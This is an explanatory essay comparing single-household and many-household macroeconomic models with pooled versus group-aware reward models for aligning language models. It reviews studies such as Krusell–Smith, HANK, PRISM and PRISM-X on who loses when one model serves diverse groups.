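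A survey of young Malaysians shows how much the choice of population could matter. Nationally, 49% supported continued privileges for the Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous groups) and 48% supported equal treatment regardless of race and religion. Among Malay respondents, 73% supported the privileges, but 65% of respondents in East Malaysia supported equal treatment. If annotators judged responses according to these views, a reward model fitted to either group would give a higher score to the answer that most of the other group rejects.

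Other evidence suggests that transfer will often succeed. Standard methods work well where evaluators largely agree, and Ghafouri and colleagues expect many judgments about clear differences in quality to reflect stable preferences. They also found that annotators' demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of their inconsistency, so a new population need not give less reliable answers. Neither Ghafouri and colleagues nor Chua and colleagues tested transfer directly by training a reward model on one population and evaluating it on another.

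Chang and colleagues' representative household predicted the effects of the capital tax rise fairly well because that policy barely changed who worked, but it predicted the effects of the labour tax cut badly because the cut did change who worked. By analogy, these results suggest a narrower prediction, that a reward model should fail mainly where a change in annotators or comparisons would reverse a close ranking. In the painkiller example, a fall in A's support from 70% to 65% is enough to reverse the ranking. If every annotator in both the old and the new population put A first, neither a new mix of people nor any number of refusals could put B ahead. Before releasing a model, developers could look for fragile rankings by giving groups of annotators different weights, removing near-copies, and checking which responses change places.

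## How well one household predicts a whole economy

Until the 1990s, economists could rarely check how much accuracy they lost by modelling a single household, because they could not solve models of a fluctuating economy with many households. *Income and Wealth Heterogeneity in the Macroeconomy* (Krusell and Smith, 1998) introduced a practical method for solving them. Households in its model had different incomes and savings, yet average wealth alone predicted the economy's path almost perfectly. For some policies, later models with many households have predicted the same effects as single-household models, but for others their predictions have differed.

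### Why average wealth was enough

In Krusell and Smith's model, each household is either employed or unemployed. It cannot insure against losing its job, so it saves, and firms use the savings as capital. The economy switches between good times, with 4% unemployment, and bad times, with 10%. To decide how much to save, a household has to forecast wages and interest rates, which depend on the total amount of capital. Future capital depends on how much everyone saves, and rich households may save differently from poor ones, so an exact forecast would require knowing the whole distribution of wealth.

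Krusell and Smith assumed instead that households look only at average capital, k. They guessed a forecasting rule, calculated how households that believed it would behave, simulated the resulting economy and estimated a new rule from the simulation. They repeated this until the rule stopped changing. The final rules for the next quarter's capital, k′, were

log k′ = 0.095 + 0.962·log k in good times, and

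log k′ = 0.085 + 0.965·log k in bad times.

Both forecasting rules had an R² of 0.999998, where 1 is a perfect fit, and a typical error of about 0.003%. Knowing more about who owned the wealth could hardly have improved the forecasts.

Wouter Den Haan later pointed out that R² makes such a rule look more accurate than it is. Each forecast starts from the true level of capital, which changes little in one quarter, so even a crude rule would score well. He preferred to run the rule forward on its own forecasts, which lets errors build up. The approximation remains accurate under this harder test. *When Inequality Matters for Macro and Macro Matters for Inequality* (Ahn, Kaplan and colleagues, 2018) reports that the most accurate of five methods in a 2010 comparison had a maximum error of 0.16%.

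Average wealth predicts the model economy so well because most households in it save nearly the same share of any extra wealth. If two households each keep 95% of any extra wealth for the next quarter, moving wealth from one to the other does not change total saving. This is Gorman's condition applied to saving, and it nearly holds in this economy. Households with almost no wealth spend much more of any gain, but they own so little of the capital that their behaviour barely affects total saving.

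Wealth in this model economy was far more equal than in the real one. The richest 1% of its households held about 3% of the wealth, compared with about 30% in the United States. Krusell and Smith therefore tried a variant in which households also differ in patience. The most patient households value consumption a year from now at about 97% of consumption today, and the least patient at about 94%. A family's patience changes roughly once a generation. These small differences raised the richest 1%'s share of wealth to 24%.

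Average wealth still predicted future average wealth almost perfectly in the variant, but total consumption no longer behaved like a single household's. Its correlation with output rose from about 0.7, close to the figure for a single household, to more than 0.8. Impatient households save little, so their spending follows their income, and they account for much of total consumption even though they own little of the capital. An average can therefore be enough to forecast a total even if no single household with ordinary preferences would behave like that total.

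Many economists remembered Krusell and Smith's simpler result, that modelling many households seemed to add little. According to Ahn and colleagues, this was one of macroeconomists' two excuses for keeping the representative agent. The other was that models with many households were too hard to solve. Ahn and colleagues answered that excuse with a method that solves the Krusell–Smith model in about a quarter of a second. The fastest method in the 2010 comparison took around seven minutes.

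They answered the second with a counterexample in which households can hold wealth in two forms, one easy to spend and the other costly to withdraw. Some households then have substantial wealth but little ready money, and spend all their disposable income. If productivity starts growing faster, a single household would spend more immediately because it expects higher income, but these households have to wait for the income to arrive, so total consumption rises less at first and more later. Average wealth no longer predicts the aggregates well in this economy. The economy also comes closer than a single household to matching the excess smoothness of national consumption and its response to predictable changes in income.

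### Models with one, two and many households

Economists now usually study government policy with New Keynesian models, which assume that prices or wages adjust slowly, so a fall in spending reduces output and employment. Auclert, Rognlie and Straub (2025), in *Fiscal and Monetary Policy with Heterogeneous Agents*, compare three versions that differ mainly in their households:

- The representative-agent version has one household, which faces no risk to its own earnings and no limit on borrowing.
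- The two-agent version has one group that spends all its after-tax income as it arrives and another that saves and borrows freely.
- The heterogeneous-agent New Keynesian (HANK) version has many households whose earnings rise and fall unpredictably. They can save but not borrow, and some are more patient than others.

Auclert and colleagues fitted the HANK version to the United States, with household wealth worth five years of national output and distributed roughly as in a 2019 survey. They also set the average marginal propensity to consume, the share of extra income that a household spends, to 0.2 within a quarter, which is near the middle of the range found in studies of real households.

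*Understanding the Macroeconomic Implications of Heterogeneity* (Auclert, Rognlie and Straub, 2026) reports a Norwegian study in which lottery winners spent about half of the money in the first year and roughly 15% in the next. A representative household would spend about 5% each year, because it spreads a gain over its whole life. A two-agent model can match the first year, but predicted spending then drops to about 4%, because only the people who spend slowly have money left. A model with many households and two kinds of savings follows the data much more closely over five years.

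The Norwegian pattern may not hold everywhere. *Heterogeneity and Aggregate Fluctuations* (Debortoli and Galí, 2025) cites studies of the 2008 US tax rebates, which found that people spent less than 30% of the money at first and that the effect lasted at most a few months. Two-agent models can match some of those findings.

### The same total for different reasons

Suppose a government spends an extra 100 and raises taxes by 100 to pay for it, while the central bank keeps the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) constant. Auclert and colleagues prove that output rises by exactly 100 in all three models, so the multiplier, the rise in output per unit of government spending, is 1. The extra production raises people's incomes by 100, and the tax takes 100 away. If each household's tax rises by as much as its earnings, nobody has a reason to change their consumption, so the result doesn't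 depend on how people would spend extra income.

The result depends on who pays the tax. Debortoli and Galí assume that the government taxes every household the same amount. People with low earnings then lose more in tax than they gain in wages, and many have no savings, so they cut their spending and the multiplier falls below 1. A representative household cannot reproduce this, because it pays the whole tax and receives all the wages.

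Interest rates give a more surprising match. If the government has no debt, Auclert and colleagues find that a change in the real interest rate has the same effect on output in all three models. Iván Werning had found this for an economy with many households in 2015. The two-agent version shows why. Let Λ be the share of people who spend all their income and S the consumption of each saver, and suppose everyone earns the same income, Y. With no investment or government spending, output equals consumption, so

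Y = Λ·Y + (1 − Λ)·S,

which simplifies to Y = S. Output follows the savers' consumption whatever the value of Λ.

For example, suppose savers are 70% of the population and a rate cut makes them consume 1% more. Total spending rises by 0.7%. This raises everyone's income, and the other 30% spend what they receive, which raises incomes again. The rounds of spending add up to 0.7/(1 − 0.3), or 1%, the same as if everyone had been a saver.

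A model with one household predicts the same total rise in consumption after a rate cut as a model with many, but through different effects. Kaplan, Moll and Violante (2018), in *Monetary Policy According to HANK*, separate the direct effect of a rate cut, which makes saving less attractive even if nobody's earnings change, from indirect effects, which come through higher earnings and lower taxes. With one household, the direct effect accounts for 99% of the rise in consumption, because the household would spend only about half a percent of a temporary gain in a quarter, so higher earnings hardly matter. The direct share falls to 69% if 30% of people spend all their income, and to 50% in a richer two-agent model with government debt and capital, while with many households it is always small.

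In Kaplan and colleagues' HANK model, even households with savings respond weakly to a rate cut. The cut makes them poorer by reducing the interest they earn, and the risk of a bad year discourages them from spending their savings. This is consistent with US evidence that between a quarter and a third of households have almost no money they can easily spend, and that national consumption reacts little to interest rates once researchers account for changes in income.

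The difference matters to a central bank, which only has to move the interest rate if people spend more because saving pays less. If they spend more because they earn more, the result also depends on whether firms hire, who gets the work and what the government does with its lower interest bill. In a model with one household, a large, brief rate cut has the same effect as a small, lasting one if the cumulative change in the rate is equal. In Kaplan and colleagues' HANK model, the large, brief cut can raise spending more because it lowers the government's interest payments sooner and leaves more money for households.

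The totals differ slightly once the government has debt. In Auclert and colleagues' main comparison, a rate cut raises output a little more with many households than with one, partly because the government passes on its interest savings as lower taxes. Changing taxes slowly would weaken the rate cut's effect on output. If recessions also make individual incomes riskier, the effect grows, because a rate cut then reduces people's need to save as a precaution. The exact match is therefore a special case, but it helps identify what causes any difference.

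### A tax cut paid for by borrowing

The models' predictions differ sharply for tax cuts that the government finances by borrowing. Suppose the government cuts taxes by 100 this year, borrows the money at 2% interest and raises taxes by 102 next year. A representative household that expects the tax increase saves the 100, earns 2 in interest and uses the total to pay the tax. Its spending does not change in either year, so the tax cut has no effect on output. Economists call this Ricardian equivalence.

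In the two-agent model, people without savings spend the tax cut, then spend less when taxes rise later. If Λ is their share of the population, output in each period changes by Λ/(1 − Λ) times the size of the tax change. With a share of 20%, a tax cut worth 1% of output raises output by 0.25%, and a later tax rise of the same size lowers it by 0.25%. After allowing for interest, the gains and losses cancel out over the whole period.

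With many households, the boost is larger and lasts much longer. Auclert and colleagues simulated a tax cut that began at 1% of output and shrank by a tenth each quarter, with the government repaying the debt over about ten years. Households spent part of the money and saved the rest. They then gradually spent these savings, which raised other people's incomes, and output stayed higher even after taxes had started to rise.

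Poorer households spend their extra savings fastest, so over time the money collects with richer households, who spend little of it. Auclert and colleagues call this "trickling up". They suggest it helps explain why spending and inflation stayed high in many countries for years after governments sent out payments during the COVID-19 pandemic. The timing fits, but shortages and energy prices also pushed up inflation in those years, so we can't tell from this episode how much trickling up contributed.

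The size of the boost also depends on who gets the tax cut. If the highest earners receive it and later repay it, output rises less at first, but the effect lasts longer. If the central bank raises interest rates in response, as many would, the boost shrinks but does not disappear. An economist using a single-household model would have predicted no effect in any of these cases.

### How many kinds of household a forecast needs

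Debortoli and Galí asked whether a simple model could reproduce the total output of a complicated one. They built three HANK models and looked for a simpler counterpart to each.

In the first, households face unpredictable incomes but can borrow as much as they could ever repay. One household was a good substitute for many. When both economies faced the same series of interest-rate surprises, the correlation between their outputs was 0.97, although output was about 1.2 times as volatile with many households. The two economies differ only because people save more when their own future looks riskier, and this motive changes mostly among poor households, whose spending is a small part of the total.

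When a tighter borrowing limit left 30% of households unable to borrow more, a model needed two types of household to approximate the economy. But the standard two-agent model made the initial effect of a rate cut almost three times too large, and wrongly predicted that better technology would lower output rather than raise it. Debortoli and Galí corrected this by giving the households that spend all their income some debt, lower earnings and a share of company profits. The adjusted model's response to interest-rate surprises was almost perfectly correlated with the full model's, and differed by only about 10% in volatility.

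In the last HANK model, people could sell shares at a cost. Most of the 30% of households at their borrowing limit now owned shares, and the two-agent model matched the results reasonably well after a further adjustment. The economist Johannes Wieland objected that a simple model has little advantage if economists must first solve the complicated one to choose its settings. Debortoli and Galí replied that economists could take the settings from direct evidence instead. Their results suggest that only a few differences between people matter for total output, but the standard two-agent model performed poorly, which shows that choosing the wrong differences can make a model inaccurate.

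In these tests the central bank did not react to the economy. When Debortoli and Galí let it raise interest rates in response to higher inflation and output, the models' predictions became so similar that they were hard to tell apart on a graph. The reason is an equation that all the models share:

π = β·π′ + κ·(y − yⁿ).

Here π is inflation, π′ is the inflation people expect next quarter, y is output, and yⁿ is what output would be if firms could change prices freely; β and κ are fixed numbers. If the central bank always keeps inflation at zero, π and π′ are both zero, so y must equal yⁿ. The central bank offsets any effect that differences between households have on spending by choosing a different interest rate.

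This works because Debortoli and Galí deliberately built models in which yⁿ does not depend on how people differ. In Chang and colleagues' simulated economy, people's differences determined who took a job and therefore how much the economy could produce. The exact result would also fail if wages adjusted slowly. Even when output is the same, the interest rate and the distribution of consumption can differ between the models. Debortoli and Galí cite several studies in which keeping inflation stable is no longer the best policy once inequality matters.

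US data on household spending give some support to the claim that differences between people have modest effects on total output. Debortoli and Galí cite David Berger, Luigi Bocola and Alessandro Dovis (2023), who used these data and found that people's inability to fully share risks accounted for only 7% of the fluctuations in output.

### Who bears the cost of a recession

A representative household can make recessions look almost harmless. Lucas (2003), in his lecture *Macroeconomic Priorities*, asked what share of its consumption such a household would give up to replace its fluctuating consumption with a steady path of the same average level. The answer is approximately

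½·γ·σ²,

where γ is its aversion to risk and σ measures how far consumption typically strays from its trend. With γ = 1 and σ = 0.032, his figure for the United States after 1947, the cost is 0.05% of consumption. A household that consumes 40,000 dollars a year would pay about 20 dollars a year to be rid of business cycles. Lucas concluded that better policies for long-run growth and efficiency offered much larger gains than further smoothing of the cycle.

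Lucas's calculation spreads the losses from each recession evenly over the population. If national consumption falls by 5%, everyone might lose 5% of their consumption, or one person in ten might lose half. The calculation gives the same result in both cases, but if γ is 3, the average loss of satisfaction is almost three times as large in the second.

Later researchers estimated the costs for households with different savings and jobs. *Revisiting the Welfare Effects of Eliminating Business Cycles* (Krusell, Toshihiko Mukoyama and colleagues, 2009) used a model in which people cannot fully insure against unemployment. *On the Distribution of the Welfare Losses of Large Recessions* (Dirk Krueger, Kurt Mitman and Fabrizio Perri, 2016) considered a severe recession. The table shows each cost as a share of lifetime consumption.

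| Estimate | What it measures | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lucas | All fluctuations, representative household | 0.05% |
| Krusell and colleagues | All fluctuations, average household | About 0.1% |
| Krusell and colleagues | The same, with long-term unemployment in the model | Up to 1% |
| Krusell and colleagues | All fluctuations, very poor and long-term unemployed | Up to about 30% |
| Krueger and colleagues | Severe recession, average household | 2.2% |
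| Krueger and colleagues | Losing a job in a severe recession, wealthiest households | 2% |
| Krueger and colleagues | Losing a job in a severe recession, low-wealth households | 5% |

Krueger and colleagues measure the harm from one bad recession, while Lucas averages over good and bad years, so their figures do not directly correct his. They also found that cutting unemployment benefits from 50% of earnings to 10% would raise the harm from losing a job to about 8% for people with little wealth.

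Estimates of how much people lose from all fluctuations depend heavily on how much of a person's unemployment risk comes from the business cycle. Krusell and Smith had concluded in 1999 that almost every group lost little and some gained. In the 2009 model, most people in the middle of the wealth distribution still gained little from stability. The largest losses fell on a small group of poor people, and most of those losses don't show up in an average.

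Some recessions also hit one group harder from the start. In one of Ahn and colleagues' simulations, a fall in the productivity of unskilled workers causes a recession that hurts low-skilled households most and increases inequality. Total consumption also responds very differently from that of a representative household, so in this case ignoring the distribution makes the forecast of it less accurate too.

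Economists' experience suggests that a representative agent can predict a total correctly while giving the wrong cause, as with interest rates, and that it cannot show which households lose. A reward model that accurately predicted average approval could have the same faults. Its developers might misunderstand why people approved of a response, and they would not know whether the dissatisfied users were scattered or belonged mostly to one group.

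### The dispute over the 2008 crisis

After the 2008 financial crisis, critics argued that the representative agent had kept economists from seeing the danger. Robert Solow told a committee of the US Congress in 2010 that the dominant models treated the economy as a single consistent person carrying out a long-term plan, and that he did not find this believable. *The Financial Crisis and the Systemic Failure of Academic Economics* (2009), by David Colander, Kirman and others, criticized models that left out the interactions between different people.

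The critics pointed to household debt, which roughly doubled in the US between 2000 and 2007. A model with one household contains no overextended borrowers and no lenders who might stop lending.

Defenders replied that the critics were attacking an old version of the theory. V. V. Chari, who spoke at the same hearing as Solow, said that models with a single agent and no financial sector had been the state of the art in the early 1980s, and that researchers had since added many kinds of differences between people. Lucas argued in *The Economist* in 2009 that the forecasts had described what to expect if no crisis occurred, and that nobody could reliably predict a crash, because investors would act on the prediction at once. *On DSGE Models* (Lawrence Christiano, Martin Eichenbaum and Mathias Trabandt, 2018) argues that economists failed because they had not appreciated the size and fragility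 of shadow banking (lending by firms that act like banks without the same regulation), a mistake they shared with regulators and most financial professionals.

Chari was right that alternatives existed, since Krusell and Smith had published a model with many households ten years before the crisis. But publication does not show that policymakers used such models, and Ahn and colleagues wrote in 2018 that most quantitative work at central banks still relied on a representative agent. Modeling many households would also not have been enough to warn of the crisis. Krusell and Smith's model had no banks, and even today's HANK models have trouble with financial crises. The representative agent made household debt easy to ignore, but the evidence doesn't establish that economists would have foreseen the crisis without it.

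The single household more plausibly encouraged a different oversight. Kaplan (2025), in *Implications of Fiscal-Monetary Interaction from HANK Models*, writes that from the 1990s large parts of the profession overlooked how government budgets and monetary policy affect each other, partly because the connection was unimportant in the standard representative-agent model. When the central bank raises interest rates, the government owes more interest and must eventually raise taxes or cut spending, unless inflation reduces its debt. A representative household receives the extra interest and pays the extra tax, so the two cancel. In reality, the interest often goes to different people from those who pay the tax.

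In Kaplan's example, a government in a model with one household cannot run a permanent deficit, excluding interest payments. In a HANK model it can, up to a limit, because people who fear losing income will hold government debt as safe savings even at a low return. A permanent deficit of 2.2% of output is possible if debt is 88% of output, the nominal interest rate is 1.9%, inflation is 2% and real growth is 2.4% a year. The real interest rate is then 2.5 percentage points below the growth rate, and 2.5% of 88 is 2.2.

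But Kaplan also credits John Cochrane, who did much to draw attention to the links between budgets and monetary policy using representative-agent models. Economists could therefore study these links while assuming one household, but the standard model's other assumptions made the links easy to leave out.

### Moll's objection to the replacement models

The models that replaced the single household also make an unrealistic assumption. Moll (2025), who helped develop them, argues in *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* that they assume households know far too much when forecasting prices. He still wants to keep the many households.

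Most of the models assume rational expectations, which means that the people in a model make forecasts that match the model's predictions. John Muth proposed the idea in 1961 with an example of a single market, where producers decide how much to make before they know the price. If they all expect a high price, they make a lot, and the price turns out low. Under rational expectations, they expect the price that their decisions will produce on average. In Muth's market, a short calculation gives this price.

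Forecasting becomes much harder in a model with many different households. Moll gives the example of a home buyer in such a model who needs to forecast interest rates. Future rates depend on how much everyone saves, which depends on what everyone owns, so the buyer would have to forecast the distribution of wealth across the whole country, or even the world, to decide on a mortgage. Economists call the resulting equation the "Monster equation", and it is hard to solve even with their most advanced computational methods. Moll argues that it is implausible to assume that ordinary households solve it. He accepts that a similar complaint applies to models with one household, but considers it much weaker there because the problem is simpler.

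He is not satisfied with Krusell and Smith's shortcut either. Their households need to know only average capital, but he doubts that real people forecast the averages and variances of the wealth distribution to guess prices. He is more sympathetic to a version in which households forecast prices directly.

The assumption also limits which questions economists can answer. To avoid solving the full problem, they often study a small, unexpected disturbance and treat its effects as proportional to its size, as Auclert and colleagues do in their comparison of the three models. This approach works well for modest changes in taxes or interest rates, but in a financial crisis a large shock can do far more damage than many small ones. Moll says that economists therefore still largely cannot study such crises with heterogeneous-agent models, although a few researchers have begun to include them.

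He proposes that a replacement should be easy enough to compute, agree with evidence about how people form expectations, and let those expectations change when policy changes. The last requirement responds to the Lucas critique, since a fixed rule for forecasting prices could fail under a new policy just as the old forecasting models did. His candidates include models in which people update simple forecasts as they see new data, and reinforcement learning, in which they find good decisions by trial and error.

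Some models already relax the assumption. Auclert and colleagues let households adjust their expectations about the economy slowly, which helps explain why interest rates take time to affect spending. Several central banks now build on this approach. But with slow expectations, consumption hardly responds directly to interest rates, so in the model, business investment has to respond first and raise people's incomes. Moll acknowledges that he has no finished alternative.

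## Who loses when one reward model serves several groups

Training one model for everyone could raise average satisfaction while making some groups worse off. Researchers have compared pooled training with methods that treat groups or individuals separately. The losses from pooling were substantial in some experiments but very small in a blind test with 530 chatbot users.

### Gains on average and losses in subgroups

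*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* provides clear evidence of harm to subgroups. It tests a group-aware training method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. The researchers chose six overlapping groups: everyone, and groups based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. They turned each person's ratings into a single comparison between two coffees and trained on those comparisons. They measured how well each group fared using the ratings of people left out of training.

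In this test, a policy is a set of probabilities for serving the four coffees. The group-aware method keeps one set for each group and gives each group a weight. Someone who belongs to several groups gets a weighted average of those groups' probabilities, and each of their comparisons updates all of those groups. Training a separate policy for every combination of five characteristics would require up to 32 policies, many with little data.

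The researchers measured distortion separately for each group, relative to that group's own best fixed mix of coffees. A distortion of 1.25 means the group received 80% of the satisfaction that mix would have given it. The table shows the distortion for the worst-served group, averaged over repeated runs.

| Method | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Group-aware training | 1.08 | 1.07 |
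| Nash learning, one policy for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Group-aware algorithm with only one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Every option equally often | 1.12 | 1.74 |

Both methods that trained one policy for everyone produced higher average satisfaction than randomly chosen coffee would have, but lower satisfaction for several groups. Group-aware training did best for all six groups, including the population as a whole, so the smaller groups' gains did not lower the average.

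The other test used six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" A language model rated them while playing sixteen personas who differed in age, education, technical background and taste in writing. Picking answers at random did badly because two of the six were factually wrong. Pooled training was much better than random for the worst-served group here, but it still gave that group only about three quarters of what its best mix would have.

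The researchers picked the coffee groups by judgment after looking at some of the data, and included groups whose tastes differed from the average, so other groups might lose less. They also limited how far training could move a policy from serving all the coffees equally often, so no policy could serve one coffee more than about 73% of the time. Stronger training might increase the losses. Neither pooled method used a standard reward model, so the tests show what groups lose when everyone shares one policy, not what they lose from Bradley–Terry scores in particular.

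### Sharing responses in proportion

A developer who doesn't know which group a user belongs to could instead train one policy that gives each group's favourite response some of the time. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, estimate how often from pooled comparisons. If 60% of people prefer film A to film B, but only 35% prefer A to film C, then A can be the favourite of at most 35%. Kim and colleagues calculate this ceiling, u, for every response and give response y the probability

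π(y) ∝ u(y)·e^(β·u(y)).

When β is zero, probabilities are proportional to the ceilings. A larger β favours the response with the highest ceiling.

The representation score divides each response's probability by the share of people who like it best and takes the lowest result. A score of 0.5 means that every response appears at least half as often as proportionality would require. The score is zero if anyone's favourite response never appears.

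The table compares the most proportional version with standard pooled training. The film test used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films from MovieLens, a film-rating website. The other three tests fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, using DPO as the pooled method. One used 1,000 simulated people's rankings of ten colours, and two used GPT-4.1 to represent groups that wanted different levels of expertise or different writing styles. The win rate is how often people prefer the trained policy's choice to a random film in the film test, or to the original model's response in the other tests.

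| Test | Proportional: win rate | Proportional: representation | Pooled: win rate | Pooled: representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 60% | 0.49 | 78% | 0 |
| Colours | 62% | 0.09 | 86% | 0 |
| Expertise | 76% | 0.14 | 77% | 0.13 |
| Writing style | 84% | 0.50 | 85% | 0.38 |

Representing the minority substantially lowered average satisfaction for films and colours because a proportional policy, unlike the group-aware method, cannot direct each response to the people who want it. Suppose 60% of people want response A and 40% want B. Always giving A satisfies 60% of people. Giving A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time satisfies an average of 52% (0.6² + 0.4²). The minority's chance of getting its favourite rises from zero to 40%, while the majority's falls from 100% to 60%.

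For expertise and writing style, pooled training did little harm. DPO represented the expertise groups almost as well as the proportional method, and the two methods had similar win rates. Kim and colleagues caution that GPT-4.1 also classified the trained models' responses, which added noise and may have hidden a larger trade-off.

### Earlier methods for handling disagreement

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) also trains one policy for everyone, but aims to help the group it serves worst. It gives each group u its own reward function r_u and looks for the policy π that solves

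max over π of min over u of E[r_u(x, y)] − β·KL(π, original model),

where E is the average over prompts x and the policy's responses y, and β sets the size of the usual penalty for moving away from the original model.

This approach can give too much influence to a group that no response would satisfy. Suppose response A scores 0.9 with most groups and 0.10 with one group, while B scores 0.5 and 0.11. If we ignore the penalty, *MaxMin-RLHF*'s rule would choose B, which lowers each other group's score by 0.4 to raise the worst-off group's by 0.01. The 2026 coffee study avoids this by comparing each group with its own best achievable result. *MPO* (2025) adds that balancing competing rewards can make training unstable and that training several reward models takes a lot of compute.

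*Distributional Preference Learning*, from 2023, detects disagreement among raters without information about which groups they belong to. Its reward model predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. The training data combined judgments from raters who had to prefer helpful answers with judgments from raters who had to prefer harmless ones. A detailed answer to a dangerous request might score high on helpfulness and low on harmlessness. An ordinary reward model could give it the same middling score as a dull answer to a safe question, but the range predicted for the dangerous answer would be much wider.

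The new model identified such conflicts without labels showing which instructions each rater had followed. The researchers suggest using wide ranges to guard against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. But a wide range shows only that people's judgments conflict, not which users disagree or which response each would want.

### How much people disagree and about what

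*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) introduced PRISM, which researchers often use to study disagreement. It contains 68,371 ratings from about 1,500 people in 75 countries and links each rating to the person's background and stated preferences. Many of the conversations are about values or controversial subjects, so PRISM probably contains more disagreement than everyday chatbot use.

An ordinary reward model predicts these choices poorly. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports about 63% accuracy for such a model on a version of PRISM for testing personalization, where guessing would give 50%. Using an underlying language model about nine times larger made almost no difference. On a similar version of Chatbot Arena, the larger model raised accuracy from 67% to 71%. A larger model therefore cannot be relied on to overcome the limits of pooling, although some of the remaining error may come from people's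 inconsistency.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger survey of value differences in everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel. The survey showed responses to 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each prompt, people chose among a balanced response, two responses with opposing values and a default response from a language model. Most of the prompts concerned either secular versus traditional values or self-expression versus economic and physical security.

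The average person in each country was close to the balanced position, but every country had many people on each side of both divisions. Some of this spread is probably due to chance. Each person saw 20 prompts, and only about seven would have concerned any one division, so even random choices would leave many people away from the centre.

The 21 language models that Zhang and colleagues tested varied much less. Their English answers were almost all secular and favoured self-expression, and matched the preferences of only 41% of people. When the researchers sampled four answers to a prompt in the usual way, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time. Separating the annotators would not help, because they cannot reveal a preference for traditional answers if they never see one.

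Zhang and colleagues relabelled PRISM's comparisons with an AI judge that consistently favoured one kind of value. Fine-tuning a model on PRISM's original responses with these new labels hardly moved it towards that value. They then asked a language model to write four responses at once with diverse values, which raised the share of sets containing a traditional answer to 60%. The judge preferred a model fine-tuned on these responses to the original model about 70% to 90% of the time.

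Agreement also depends on the task. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on average, 84% of annotators sided with the majority on summaries of Reddit posts, compared with 74% and 63% in two datasets of general chatbot responses, HelpSteer2 and MultiPref. Small panels inflate these figures. Four people choosing at random would produce an average majority of 69%, and three would produce 75%, so the chatbot datasets show little agreement beyond chance. This could mean that people want different things, or that many of the responses were about equally good.

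Demographic groups explain only part of the disagreement. Halpern and colleagues point out that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, but they do not say what percentage of the disagreement these traits explain. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues' survey found wide differences within each country.

### A test in which pooling cost little

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries about two years later. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which:

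- The base model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.
- A pooled model, which the researchers fine-tuned on everyone's PRISM choices with DPO.
- A personalized model, which they fine-tuned on the same data with a separate learned code for each person.
- A prompted model, which received a written description of the person.

The conversations covered a free topic, the person's values, a controversial subject and emotional wellbeing. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the pooled model 4.33 points above the base model and the personalized model 5.78 points above it, so pooling achieved three quarters of the personalized model's improvement. When people ranked the models after talking to them, the difference between the pooled and personalized models was not statistically significant. Kirk and colleagues found no sign that people's preferences among the models depended on the subject of the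 conversation.

The prompted model did 3.61 points worse than the base model. Descriptions based only on demographic facts, such as age, gender and employment, produced an average rating of 52, compared with 59 for descriptions that also drew on the person's earlier choices. Much of the prompted model's disadvantage came from its shorter answers, and a more capable model might make better use of the same information.

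Kirk and colleagues had thought that training on people with contradictory wishes might produce a model that suited nobody well. The small gap suggests that the participants shared many preferences, but it could have other explanations. When people return to the same topics, their prompts partly identify them, so a pooled model can learn what suits people who ask about those topics. PRISM's responses also varied little in the values they expressed, so a personalized model had less to learn.

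An average of 1.46 points could also hide a larger loss for a minority. The average would be the same if 10% of people preferred the personalized model by 14.6 points and everyone else liked both models equally. Kirk and colleagues' main results are averages over all participants, so they do not identify a worst-off group.

### Whether a few types are enough

Economists found that models with only one or two kinds of household could sometimes reproduce the total output of a model with many, when they chose the differences between households well. If the same holds for alignment, using a few reward functions instead of one should remove most of the loss from pooling groups.

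In 2025 experiments, Halpern and colleagues trained up to eight reward functions on each of four datasets. They wanted the weighted share of functions that scored each response higher to match the share of annotators who preferred it. Often, two to four functions matched the annotators better than any single function could, and the improvement tapered off at around six.

This looks like strong support for the prediction, but much of it follows from arithmetic. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B. In this test, a single function has to choose a side, so the best it can do is represent the 70% as 100%, a squared error of 0.3², or 0.09. Three functions that each copied a randomly chosen annotator would have an average squared error of

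0.7 × 0.3 / 3 = 0.07.

With k randomly chosen annotators, the average squared error is at most 1/(4k), even if everyone in the population is different. The gains from adding functions therefore taper off whether or not people fall into a few types.

The experiment also does not compare the set of functions with an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model, which can represent a 70–30 split through the gap between two scores. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many mixtures of preferences can produce the same percentages, so the functions need not correspond to real groups of people.

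The coffee study is more direct evidence because it measures satisfaction. Group-aware training used only five characteristics and reduced the worst group's distortion from 1.28 under Nash learning to 1.08, removing about 70% of the excess over 1. But the researchers measured losses only for the groups they had named, so people with unusual tastes within those groups could still have lost a lot. To test the prediction properly, researchers would need to vary the number of types and measure how much each added type helped people outside the groups used in training.

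### What the alternatives cost

Serving people separately requires more data from each of them. The median annotator in PRISM made 19 comparisons. Zhang and colleagues collected a new dataset, Community Alignment, with a median of 67. More than 2,500 of its prompts have judgments from at least ten people, so researchers can see disagreement about the same responses.

Group-aware training can work with one comparison per person, but the sample must still include enough members of small groups. The upper bound on the method's error for a group shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons from that group. For the same bound, a group that makes up 1% of the population therefore needs a total sample about ten times as large as a group that makes up 10%. Adding more groups of the same size increases the required sample only slightly.

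Someone also has to choose the groups before training, because the guarantees in the coffee study apply only to those groups. The guarantees are much stronger if a group's members share a favourite response. If group membership is unrelated to what people want, the method cannot guarantee a better result than pooled Nash learning. A developer must also know which groups a user belongs to when the model responds, which could mean storing sensitive information.

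Participants in *PRISM-X* cared how developers learned their preferences. On a 0–100 acceptability scale, they gave an average of 74 to methods that used preferences or ratings they had deliberately provided, and 52 to methods that inferred preferences from sources such as demographics or chat history. They were least comfortable with personalization based on psychological traits or physical responses.

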